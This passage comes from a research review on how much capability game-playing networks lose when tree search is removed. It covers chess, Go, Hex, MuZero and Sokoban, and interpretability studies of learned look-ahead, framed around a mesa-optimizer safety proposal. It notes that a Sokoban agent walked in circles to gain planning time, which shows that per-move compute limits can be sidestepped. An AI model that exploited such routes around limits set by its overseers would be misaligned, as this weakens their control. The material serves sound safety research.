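They conclude that depth helps up to about 16 layers, though most of the gain came by 8. The 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one, which is hard to explain by depth and may reflect an unlucky training run. The deeper networks also had narrower layers to keep the parameter count fixed, so the lack of improvement from 16 to 32 layers could mean that the extra depth didn't help or that the loss of width cancelled its benefit.

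The two larger transformers, with 136M and 270M parameters, have layers of the same width, but the first has 8 layers and the second has 16. Halving the depth, and with it the parameter count, reduced the tournament rating by only 40 points, which lowers the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 44%. Against bots on Lichess, the difference was 143 points. Capping this design at 8 layers would have weakened it modestly, but Ruoss and colleagues did not train a large network with fewer than 8.

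Puzzle scores don't translate directly into playing strength. As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained the Leela network further on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. A puzzle has a winning move, whereas most positions in a game require judging small advantages. The 27-percentage-point difference in puzzle accuracy between 2 and 16 layers may therefore correspond to a large or fairly small loss of Elo.

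Forced checkmates are a more specific test of how far ahead a network can look in one pass. Miłosz and colleagues gave the original Leela transformer 20,000 positions for each length of mate up to four moves, and 4,465 with a mate in five. A position counted as solved only if the network's first choice kept the forced mate at every turn.

| Length of mate | Solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
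|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Longer mates offer more chances to go wrong, so the success rate would fall even if every move were equally hard. The last column roughly corrects for this by dividing each success rate by the rate for mates one move shorter. For example, the network solves 58.0% of mates in five and 77.2% of mates in four, which gives an estimated 75% chance of finding the right first move in a mate in five. This estimate assumes that the mates left after a correct first move are as hard as the test mates of that length. If so, the network finds the right first move less often as the mate gets more distant, as one would expect if a single pass could look only a limited way ahead. But the decline may also occur because long mates resemble the training positions less than short ones do.

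### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

In blitz games (games of a few minutes) on Lichess, the 270M transformer reached a rating of 2,895 over 174 games against humans and 2,299 over 228 games mostly against bots. Ruoss and colleagues called the rating against humans grandmaster level.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for why the network's rating is almost 600 points lower against bots than against humans. Humans usually resign lost positions, whereas bots play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. Humans and bots on Lichess also seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Finally, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more reliably. Strong players who reviewed its games for the study found that when it lost to a bot, the cause was usually a single blunder. In one game the network captured a pawn with its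 bishop, and a simple pawn move in reply won the bishop. A search two or three moves deep would normally catch such an error.

The player still used some search in these games. When its top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the program consulted Stockfish and, if Stockfish agreed, played Stockfish's choice. Ruoss and colleagues added this rule because the network kept switching between ways to win and sometimes drew games it was winning. They also added a check for moves that would immediately draw by repetition, because the network sees only the current board. The Stockfish rule applied only to positions that were already won, so it probably did little to help the player reach them, but it did help convert them into points.

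Miłosz and colleagues reject the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind and use "master" instead. They point out that online ratings are much higher than ratings from over-the-board play, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where each player has hours. The extra time would help a human play better but wouldn't help a network that makes a fixed number of passes per move. Ruoss and colleagues themselves limit their claim to games against humans.

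The lower rating better indicates how much search adds to playing strength, because a developer who gave up search would be competing with other machines, which exploit blunders that most humans overlook in a fast game.

### Unfamiliar positions

In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, search is most valuable when there are too many situations for training to cover. Chess960 is a partial test of this. It uses the normal pieces and rules but shuffles the back rank into one of 960 possible starting positions.

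Ruoss and colleagues found that their 9M transformer, rated 2,054 on Lichess in ordinary chess, was rated 1,539 against bots in Chess960. They did not report a Chess960 result for the larger networks. Lichess rates the variant separately, so the 515-point drop is an imprecise measure of how much worse the network played.

*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained a 270M transformer on ChessBench to name the best move directly, without comparing legal moves, and had it play five weakened versions of Stockfish in ordinary chess and in Chess960. In ordinary chess it finished third of six, 115 points above Stockfish at skill level 2 (out of 20). In Chess960 it finished fifth, 124 points below the same opponent. Relative to each of the five Stockfish versions, its rating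 was between 224 and 253 points lower in the unfamiliar game. Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so unfamiliar openings don't fully explain the drop.

Against humans and bots on Lichess, the network played about equally well in ordinary chess (rated 1,550) and Chess960 (1,571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on familiar patterns and openings, and so also play worse in Chess960. Stockfish plays both games the same way, by searching from the current position. If this explanation is right, lacking search is a greater disadvantage in unfamiliar situations, but only against opponents that have it.

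In unfamiliar positions, the network still played mostly legal moves, but fewer of them were good. Mészáros and colleagues tested it on combinations of pieces they had removed from the training data, such as three white queens. About 97% of its moves were legal, but only 30% matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56% on ordinary test positions. In an artificial set with up to 15 knights and four rooks, 90% of its moves were legal and 2% matched Stockfish's choice.

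The network came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. That result is harder to interpret because the network had no information about Black's different goal, while its opponents ran a version of Stockfish with the Horde rules built in. The network still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, presumably because capturing pieces usually helps in both games.

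Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for a similar weakness inside the 270M network of Ruoss and colleagues. They trained simple classifiers to recognize strategic ideas, such as control of the centre, from the network's activations. Classifiers trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960, where the accuracy of the best type fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. The drop could equally come from the classifiers, which had also seen only ordinary chess, so the games against Stockfish are stronger evidence.

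These results all concern fairly weak networks. Mészáros and colleagues' network lost ground to Stockfish set to less than a quarter of its maximum skill level. A developer could add Chess960 games to the training data, but that would help with Chess960 and not with the next variant, whereas a search engine needs only the new rules and a reasonable way to evaluate positions.

### Go and games with hidden information

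The largest reported gap is in Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives an Elo rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go entirely from games against itself, and 3,055 for the same network without search. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would be expected to win about five games in a million against the full program.

No match could confirm the 2,130-point gap in Go, because it is calculated by adding up the gaps between a series of intermediate programs. It also can't be compared directly with the 566-point gap in chess, where draws compress the scale. The bare network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015. In about two years, better training had nearly made up for the lack of search when compared with AlphaGo Fan, while the new program with search was about 2,000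 points ahead of AlphaGo Fan.

Search is harder to use when players can't see everything. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible game states in Stratego at about 10^535, and each side hides the identity of its pieces. A chess program can search from the position on the board, but a Stratego program would have to consider many possible arrangements of the enemy pieces, as well as what the opponent may have guessed about its own.

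DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, is model-free: it learned a policy by playing against itself, without building a model of the game to plan with. Its training method steered it toward an equilibrium, a way of playing that an opponent can't exploit. DeepNash reached third place among the players on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and won nearly every match against existing bots. Former world champion Vincent de Boer comments in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that he had never before seen a program come close to beating an experienced human.

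In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer policy for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the policy beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it led the public rankings for ten consecutive weeks.

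Learned policies can therefore be very strong in games where a tree search is hard to build, and a ban on external search might reduce performance less there than in chess or Go. The results do not measure the loss, because the opponents were humans and older bots rather than the same policy with search added. In chess, the 270M transformer also seemed very strong until it played opponents that used search.

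## Training experiments: how far extra training replaces search

A developer who gives up search at play time can train the network more instead. To measure how much extra training is needed to replace search, researchers need many networks with different amounts of training, each tested with different amounts of search. This would take a lot of compute in chess, so the best measurement comes from a simpler game.

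### An exchange rate in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose it because the board can be any size. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each network learned by playing against itself, with a 64-node tree search choosing every move. A node is one position in the tree and takes about one forward pass. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so he set perfect play at zero Elo and rated every network relative to it.

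Over the range where networks were improving steadily, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search at test time from 1 node to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a network play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute, down to the minimum of a single node.

To cut test-time compute by a factor of *r*, a developer has to multiply training compute by about *r*^0.85 (the exponent is log 10 / log 15).

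| Search given up | Training compute needed |
|---|---|
| 8 nodes | 6 times as much |
| 64 nodes | 34 times as much |
| 512 nodes | 200 times as much |

The table assumes that the network stays the same size, because Jones's rate applies to computation and a larger network uses more of it per node. Together with his figure of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation, that rate implies that a 64-node search adds about 770 points. This is more than either AlphaZero or Leela gained from 400 simulations in the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, though draws compress the Elo scale in chess and Hex has none. If the same rate held in chess, which nobody has checked, replacing 400 simulations would take about 160 times the training.

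Whether replacing search with extra training saves computation overall depends on how much the system is used. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyzes Jones's data, puts one of his networks at about 4.12 million operations per node, so a 64-node search takes 264 million operations per move. Suppose that training the network took 10^15 operations. Multiplying this by 34 adds 3.3 × 10^16 operations and saves about 260 million per move, so the savings exceed the added training after about 130 million moves. That is more than three million games on a 9×9 board, where a player makes at most 41 moves per game. A research group would probably never play that many, but a popular online service might.

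Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training, and he was surprised by how easily extra training replaced search. A search during play only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve choices across all positions. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues leads to the same expectation. Although a 9×9 Hex board has an enormous number of positions, replacing search took only a modest amount of extra training, probably because the positions have a lot in common.

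Extra training may replace less search on other problems. Jones measured the rate on one board size in one game, and his best networks already played that game perfectly. When perfect play is achievable, a network without search can catch up completely. On harder problems, the training needed to reach a given standard grows quickly. In Hex, each one-step increase in the width of the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

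There is also search inside the training that Jones varied. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), a study of Connect Four and Pentago, gives the compute spent on self-play as

*C* = *S* × *T* × *F* × *D*,

where *S* is the number of training steps, *T* the number of search simulations per move, *F* the cost of a forward pass and *D* the number of new positions needed for each step. With 64 simulations per move, about 98% of the forward passes in self-play are there only because of the search. Training for 34 times as long therefore means running 34 times as much search. Jones's rate is the price of banning search at play time while still allowing it in training.

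### Planning while learning and planning while acting

To separate the two uses of search, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched them off one at a time in MuZero. This DeepMind program is a successor to AlphaZero that isn't given the rules of the game. It learns a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves, and runs its tree search inside that model. The search has three uses:

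- it produces the targets that the policy network learns to match;
- it chooses the moves during training, and so determines which situations the network learns from;
- it chooses the moves when the finished agent is tested.

Hamrick and colleagues tested the variants on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small version of Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and control of three simulated bodies. They scored each variant on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

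| Use of tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of look-ahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and at test time | 100% |

An agent that searched throughout training but not afterwards lost about 10 points, while one that never searched more than one step ahead lost 53. For a typical task in this set, search was therefore much more valuable during training than after it.

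Two tasks were exceptions to the median, however. Search at test time made a large difference in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. The Go result is consistent with the large gaps in chess and Hex. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many of the other standard tasks don't require much sophisticated reasoning. Even in Go and Sokoban, searching only two steps deep during training was enough for reasonable performance.

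The comparison also probably exaggerates the value of search in training. Every variant took the same number of learning steps, but the ones that searched used far more computation per step. The experiment doesn't show how well the one-step agent would have done if it had trained for longer and used the same amount of computation.

More search at test time didn't reliably help either. When Hamrick and colleagues increased the number of simulations to 625, the median score fell 4.7 points below the normal agent's, possibly because small errors in the learned model add up over long sequences of moves. They also trained Pac-Man agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with a perfect simulator helped somewhat, mainly for agents that had seen few mazes, but the agents still did much worse than if they had been trained on the new mazes. This differs from Chess960, where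 Stockfish's search works well in unfamiliar positions. MuZero uses its learned policy and value estimates to guide its search, and those estimates are poor in unfamiliar mazes.

### Searchless players learn from search

The strongest chess networks that play without search still depended on search in training. Ruoss and colleagues used 8,864 days of Stockfish computation to label their training data. In that time, Stockfish could have chosen a move in each of 530 million positions, so the networks reduce the total amount of search only if they play more than 530 million moves.

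Leela's networks depended on games the engine played against itself with search. Generating such games can take most of a project's hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play games and 64 to train the network on them, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026).

A ban on search at play time therefore moves much of the search into training. This may be acceptable for the safety proposal, because a hand-written search that labels training data isn't a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues suggested a penalty on running time with a similar aim. But a network that learns to imitate a search could develop its own look-ahead.

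The method also requires a problem that a program can search. Chess has exact rules and a clear result, so a program can try out billions of moves. Nobody has a comparable simulator for running a company or negotiating a contract, so a developer working on those tasks would have no search results for the network to copy.

### Learning with no search at all

Two recent projects trained game players from scratch without search. Liu and Wang's Go program, QZero, uses a single network that predicts the eventual result of every possible move in one pass. The network learns by matching its prediction for a move to its predictions for the position that follows, with the sign reversed because the opponent moves next. At the start, this means matching random predictions to other random predictions, and in three attempts the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. Liu and Wang solved the problem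 by first training on the final results of games.

After five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero settled at the amateur rank of 5 dan on an online platform, an estimated Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. The QZero paper describes this as comparable to AlphaGo's network alone, without search, which had a rating of about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network, which learned from search, was about 1,000 points stronger than QZero when playing without it. But QZero was still improving when it was tested and had used very little hardware, so the difference can't all be due to the lack of search in training.

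Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, made a more controlled comparison. Their program, KLENT, also predicts a result *Q* for each move, and it updates the probability π of choosing that move with a formula instead of a search:

new probability ∝ exp((*Q* + β log π) / (α + β)).

A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one, and a larger α keeps its moves more varied. Ota and colleagues gave KLENT and several search-based methods the same network design and trained them on five games: 9×9 Go, Hex, Othello and small versions of chess and shogi. They measured the amount of training by the number of simulated moves, including those inside a search, and tested all the programs without search.

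KLENT needed 75 million simulated moves of training to win half its games on average against a fixed set of opponents. The best search-based method, a more efficient version of AlphaZero called Gumbel AlphaZero, needed 300 million. KLENT kept its lead when every program used an 800-simulation search at play time. After 800 million simulated moves of training, it won 77% of its games on average, compared with 54% for Gumbel AlphaZero and 32% for AlphaZero.

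Training without search can therefore be more efficient on a small budget. Ota and colleagues think it helps most in games with many legal moves, where a search has more to examine. KLENT had a clear advantage in Hex and 9×9 Go, which average about 91 and 42 legal moves, and was only competitive in small versions of chess and shogi, which average fewer than ten. But it also did well in Othello, which averages eight. Dropping search doesn't account for the whole fourfold saving, because KLENT also used a better method to train its value predictions than the search-based programs did. Ota and colleagues make no claim about very large budgets, where AlphaZero's method has produced its best results.

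Miłosz and colleagues combined the two approaches by taking Leela's network, which had been trained on the results of search, and training it further without search. Their method made a move more likely if the network's estimate of the position rose after the move and less likely if it fell. A penalty discouraged the network from abandoning moves that the original network had rated highly. Without any such restraint, the network ended up playing a single opening line almost every time.

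This raised the network's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%. The same version's playing strength stayed about level, with a gain of 12 Elo points (±8). The puzzle gain alone is weak evidence of strength, since training only on puzzles had lowered the same network's rating by about 260 Elo.

The retrained network's improvements still depended on its original training. Miłosz and colleagues looked at 6,840 puzzle positions where the original network had chosen a wrong move. The retrained network got 1,595 of them right, or 23%. Its success rate was about 41% where the original had given the correct move a probability above 30%. In the 390 positions where the original had given the correct move less than 5%, the retrained network got none right. Training without search had promoted moves that the original network already ranked near the top, and that ranking came from a tree search.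 Longer training might not change this, because the penalty protects only the moves that the original network favoured.

### Written search and short look-ahead

Some designs keep a limited amount of search at play time. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* describes two of them for chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. In one, a language model proposes moves and evaluates positions for a Monte Carlo tree search, without help from a game engine. In the other, the model learns to write out a search tree as text and then state its choice. The paper calls this "internal search", but it is a form of extended reasoning, because the tree is in the model's written output and not in the network's activations.

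Both methods played substantially better than the same model without search, and the system reached grandmaster level in chess while doing an amount of search closer to a human's than to a conventional engine's. The version that writes out its search would keep searching even if a developer deleted all the tree-search code, so only a ban on extended reasoning would stop it.

Another way to limit search is to fix its depth and width in advance. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) did this in SOLIS, a chess program they describe in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*. Its network turns each position into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Hamara and colleagues trained it on 5 million positions from ChessBench to place positions close together if Stockfish gave them similar winning chances. They then averaged the points for positions that White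 is certain to win, did the same for Black, and drew an arrow from Black's average to White's. The further a position lies along the arrow, the better it is for White.

To choose a move, SOLIS embeds every position it could reach, keeps the best few and repeats this from each, assuming both sides choose their best moves. When it looks five plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and keeps three moves each time, it examines at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 positions. With this search it was rated above 2,500 against versions of Stockfish limited to various strengths. Keeping three moves was clearly better than keeping one or two, but keeping five added little, so most of the further gain came from looking deeper.

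A short search can also make up for a small network. The larger version of SOLIS has 41 million parameters and the smaller has 0.8 million, yet both passed a rating of 2,500 when searching five plies deep. Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter transformer had a lower rating, 2,299, though on a different scale.

Hamara and colleagues also matched SOLIS against Stockfish with both limited to the same depth. At five plies, the larger version of SOLIS won by 110 points to 90. They credit the quality of its embeddings, since SOLIS searched "far fewer nodes", but it did so only at the shallower depths. At three plies, Stockfish averaged 137 positions per move and SOLIS examined at most 40. At five plies, Stockfish averaged 338, slightly below SOLIS's maximum of 364, although Stockfish examined more than 10,000 on its hardest moves. Stockfish is also far weaker at five plies than in normal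 play, so the match doesn't show that good embeddings can replace a deep search.

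## Experiments inside networks: the search that remains when external search is removed

Most of the searchless chess players described so far learned from search. A network can imitate search by storing a huge number of patterns or by working out future moves inside its own layers. Deleting the tree-search code leaves any such internal look-ahead in place.

The 566 Elo points that Leela loses without its tree search therefore don't include any strength it gets from internal look-ahead. If it lost that look-ahead too, it might play much worse, or about as well if it relies mostly on patterns. Playing strength alone can't show which is true, so researchers have examined what the networks compute.

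### Tracing a future move through Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Like Chessformer, the network treats each square as a token, so each square has its own activations and researchers can test what the network stores there.

The experiment began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line for both sides. Move numbers count both players' moves, so the 1st move is the player's, the 2nd is the opponent's reply and the 3rd is the player's next move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should hold some information about the rook's later move to h4.

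Many puzzles are easy to solve from familiar patterns. To find those more likely to need look-ahead, Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- the weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%;
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%;
- the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line had one obvious continuation.

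About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The main experiment on them used a method called activation patching.

1. The researchers changed the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn or moving a piece. They chose a change that made Leela reject the winning move but hardly affected the weak network.
2. They ran Leela on the changed position and saved its activations.
3. They ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations on one square at one layer with the saved ones.
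4. They measured how much less likely Leela was to choose the winning move.

Jenner and colleagues measured the drop in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the winning move. A large drop means the square held information the network needed at that layer.

In the early layers, the square with the changed piece mattered most, and in the last layers, the destination of the 1st move did. Both results follow from the network's design. In the middle layers, however, the destination of the 3rd move stood out. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

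They then looked for the part of the network that uses this information. An attention head copies information between tokens, which here are squares, and a number for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares sets how much it copies. One of Leela's 360 heads, called L12H12, had a much larger effect than any other. It often carries information from the destination of the 3rd move to the destination of the 1st, where the network uses it to choose its present move. Setting the number for this one pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. This had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together.

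Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. This should prevent the network from working out what the rook would do there. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

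Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations. Given the destination of the 1st move, the probe identified the destination of the 3rd with 92% accuracy. A similar probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. A probe can't show that the network uses the information it reads, but the patching and attention experiments suggest that Leela does.

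The effects vary a lot between puzzles. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where the single connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Jenner told Filan that the effects were usually large where they appeared, but that some puzzles showed none.

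### More distant moves and alternative lines

These experiments followed one line of play in each puzzle, so they are evidence of look-ahead rather than search. Jenner explained in a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong that a network could consider one promising line and, if it turns out badly, fall back on a safe move without examining where that leads. He strongly suspected that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but his evidence was anecdotal and he never ran a systematic experiment. He told Filan that in a few puzzles with two ways to force checkmate, interfering with one left the network's evaluation high, while interfering with both made it fall sharply.

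Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer lines and to puzzles with two good moves. He found traces of the 5th and 7th moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The 7th appeared to be near the network's limit, since probes identified its destination with low accuracy, though still better than on a random network.

L12H12 also carried information back from these later moves. It responded to certain patterns of squares whether they occurred at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances, as a look-ahead algorithm would, instead of storing a separate rule for each.

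To test alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. When he disrupted the square of the follow-up to one of them, Leela often became more likely to choose the other. Its choice between them therefore depended partly on what each would allow two moves later. This is closer to search, but Cruz acknowledged that he couldn't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

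In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated each layer with a large set of simpler units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each of the network's two highest-rated moves, they found the 100 features that influenced it most. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their features, and this fell to 1.6% when the network rated one move clearly above the other. Switching off a feature for one move affected later features for that move far more than later features for the other.

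BT4 therefore seems to evaluate its candidate moves in parallel and largely separately. However, part of this separation comes from the network's design. The network scores each move from the activations on its start and end squares, so moves between different squares should involve different features even if the network computes nothing about later moves. The low overlap is evidence that BT4 evaluates several candidates, but not that it computes what would happen after each one.

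### The case for stored patterns

A commenter on Jenner's LessWrong post objected that the experiments don't show look-ahead. He suggested that Leela may have learned patterns that span several moves. In the knight puzzle, it could first learn that the knight move is often good when a rook can reach the h-file and the king has no escape. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to block the check. Such a pattern depends on whether h4 is available to the rook, so disrupting h4 would harm the prediction even if the network never considered moving the rook there.

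The two explanations lead to different predictions about new situations. Suppose the training data contained no positions with a blocking bishop. A network that works through the moves could still detect the block, because it has learned how bishops move, while a network that relies on the pattern would miss it. The commenter proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leaving one tactical theme out of the checkmate training. If the network looks ahead, it should still predict checkmates with that theme by following its own moves to the end.

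Jenner replied that the two explanations are ends of a continuous spectrum. A network could learn the knight trick for those exact squares, for any position along the edge of the board, or for any defender that can't recapture. Each of these rules is more general than the last, and there is no obvious point at which patterns become an algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. He agreed that it probably doesn't run a fully general search, but thought the attention heads were evidence that it uses the same mechanism in many kinds of position.

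Cruz found that L12H12 works the same way at different distances, which supports Jenner's view, but nobody in the exchange reported running the proposed test. Searchless networks play worse in Chess960, which suggests that patterns matter too, though those were different networks that learned from Stockfish.

The disagreement affects how much capability a ban on look-ahead would remove. If Leela mostly relies on patterns, a developer could forbid look-ahead and lose little playing strength. If it mostly relies on a general mechanism, a network without that mechanism would need to store far more patterns to play as well, as in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues. Jenner thought a lot of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, where the mechanisms he found seem much less common.

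### Correct solutions that never reach the output

The network may also find correct moves that it does not play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final move-choosing step to the activations at each layer to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final layer gave a wrong one.

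The correct move was usually forceful, involving a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68%, the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these positions and found that the look-ahead worked much as before. A probe could read the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Leela's value output also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose in 97% of cases.

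The researchers suspected that the later layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in the forgotten puzzles. To test this, they added a fixed adjustment to the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92%. Puzzles reward risky moves more than ordinary games do, so the adjustment might not make Leela a better player overall.

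When Sandmann and colleagues took these positions and ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move. Training targets for these positions would therefore favor the correct move over the cautious one. The network seems to have learned from other positions to prefer cautious moves, and applied that preference where it doesn't fit.

Lin and colleagues found a similar conflict in BT4. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 29% and preferred a pawn capture. When they removed a white pawn irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability rose to 92%.

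A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a network has no internal look-ahead. Removing look-ahead from Leela today might also reduce its strength by less than look-ahead could contribute, because Leela discards solutions it has found. If a developer found a way to use those solutions, a ban on look-ahead would reduce the network's strength by more.

### Plans in Sokoban

Leela's training data came from search, which might explain why it learned to look ahead. But researchers have also found plans in agents that play Sokoban and weren't trained on data from search. In Sokoban, the player has to push each box onto a target in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

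In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained an agent to play a box-pushing game without a built-in model of the game or tree search. They rewarded it for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, with a small penalty for every step. Its best recurrent network had three layers and ran them three times before each move. The agent solved more levels when it had extra time to compute at the start, so the researchers suggested that it was planning internally.

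Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for these plans in an agent of the same design. They said an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained a probe to read the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square. Together, these directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

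The routes changed as the network computed. In one level, the agent started with a short route, dropped it when it proved impossible and built a longer one. It extended its routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and worked on several boxes in parallel. Bush and colleagues could also make the agent follow a different plan by altering these internal directions. During training, the agent began to form plans when it began to benefit from extra computation.

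Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how far ahead the network plans and how much those plans control its moves. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the box moved in the new direction 49% of the time. Many of the failed changes would have got a box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one worked, the success rate was 83%.

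Making the agent look at the same board for six steps before it could act also raised its success rate by 4.7%. During those steps, its plans became longer and more accurate. The benefit was larger on levels with long solutions. Without the extra time, the agent often pushed its first box too early on levels where doing so could block the rest of the solution.

The agent had also found its own way to get more time to plan. It sometimes walked in circles before making a push it couldn't undo, and its plans changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times. A limit on computation per move would therefore not stop an agent from planning for longer if the task allows it to delay.

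Agents of this design play Sokoban better than MuZero, which uses a tree search, according to a comparison that Bush and colleagues cite. This suggests that giving up external search need not reduce performance in this game. But these agents plan inside the network, so the comparison doesn't measure how much capability they would lose under a ban on internal search.

Researchers have disagreed about whether this planning counts as search. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their agent did not compare several plans and choose the best. They found no sign that it stored a value for each plan, and the levels where extra time helped it weren't those where a standard search algorithm examines more positions.

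A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Some of its weights encode how each push changes a box's position, and the network uses them to extend routes step by step. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking. The network rejects and replaces bad routes, as a search does, but it need not score each complete plan.

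### Planning ahead in language models

There is less evidence for language models. Jenner and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pal and colleagues could partly read a language model's later words from its activations at an earlier word. A model could carry some of this information without planning, because information that helps predict the next word often helps predict the one after it. The study did not focus on whether the model uses the information to choose its current word.

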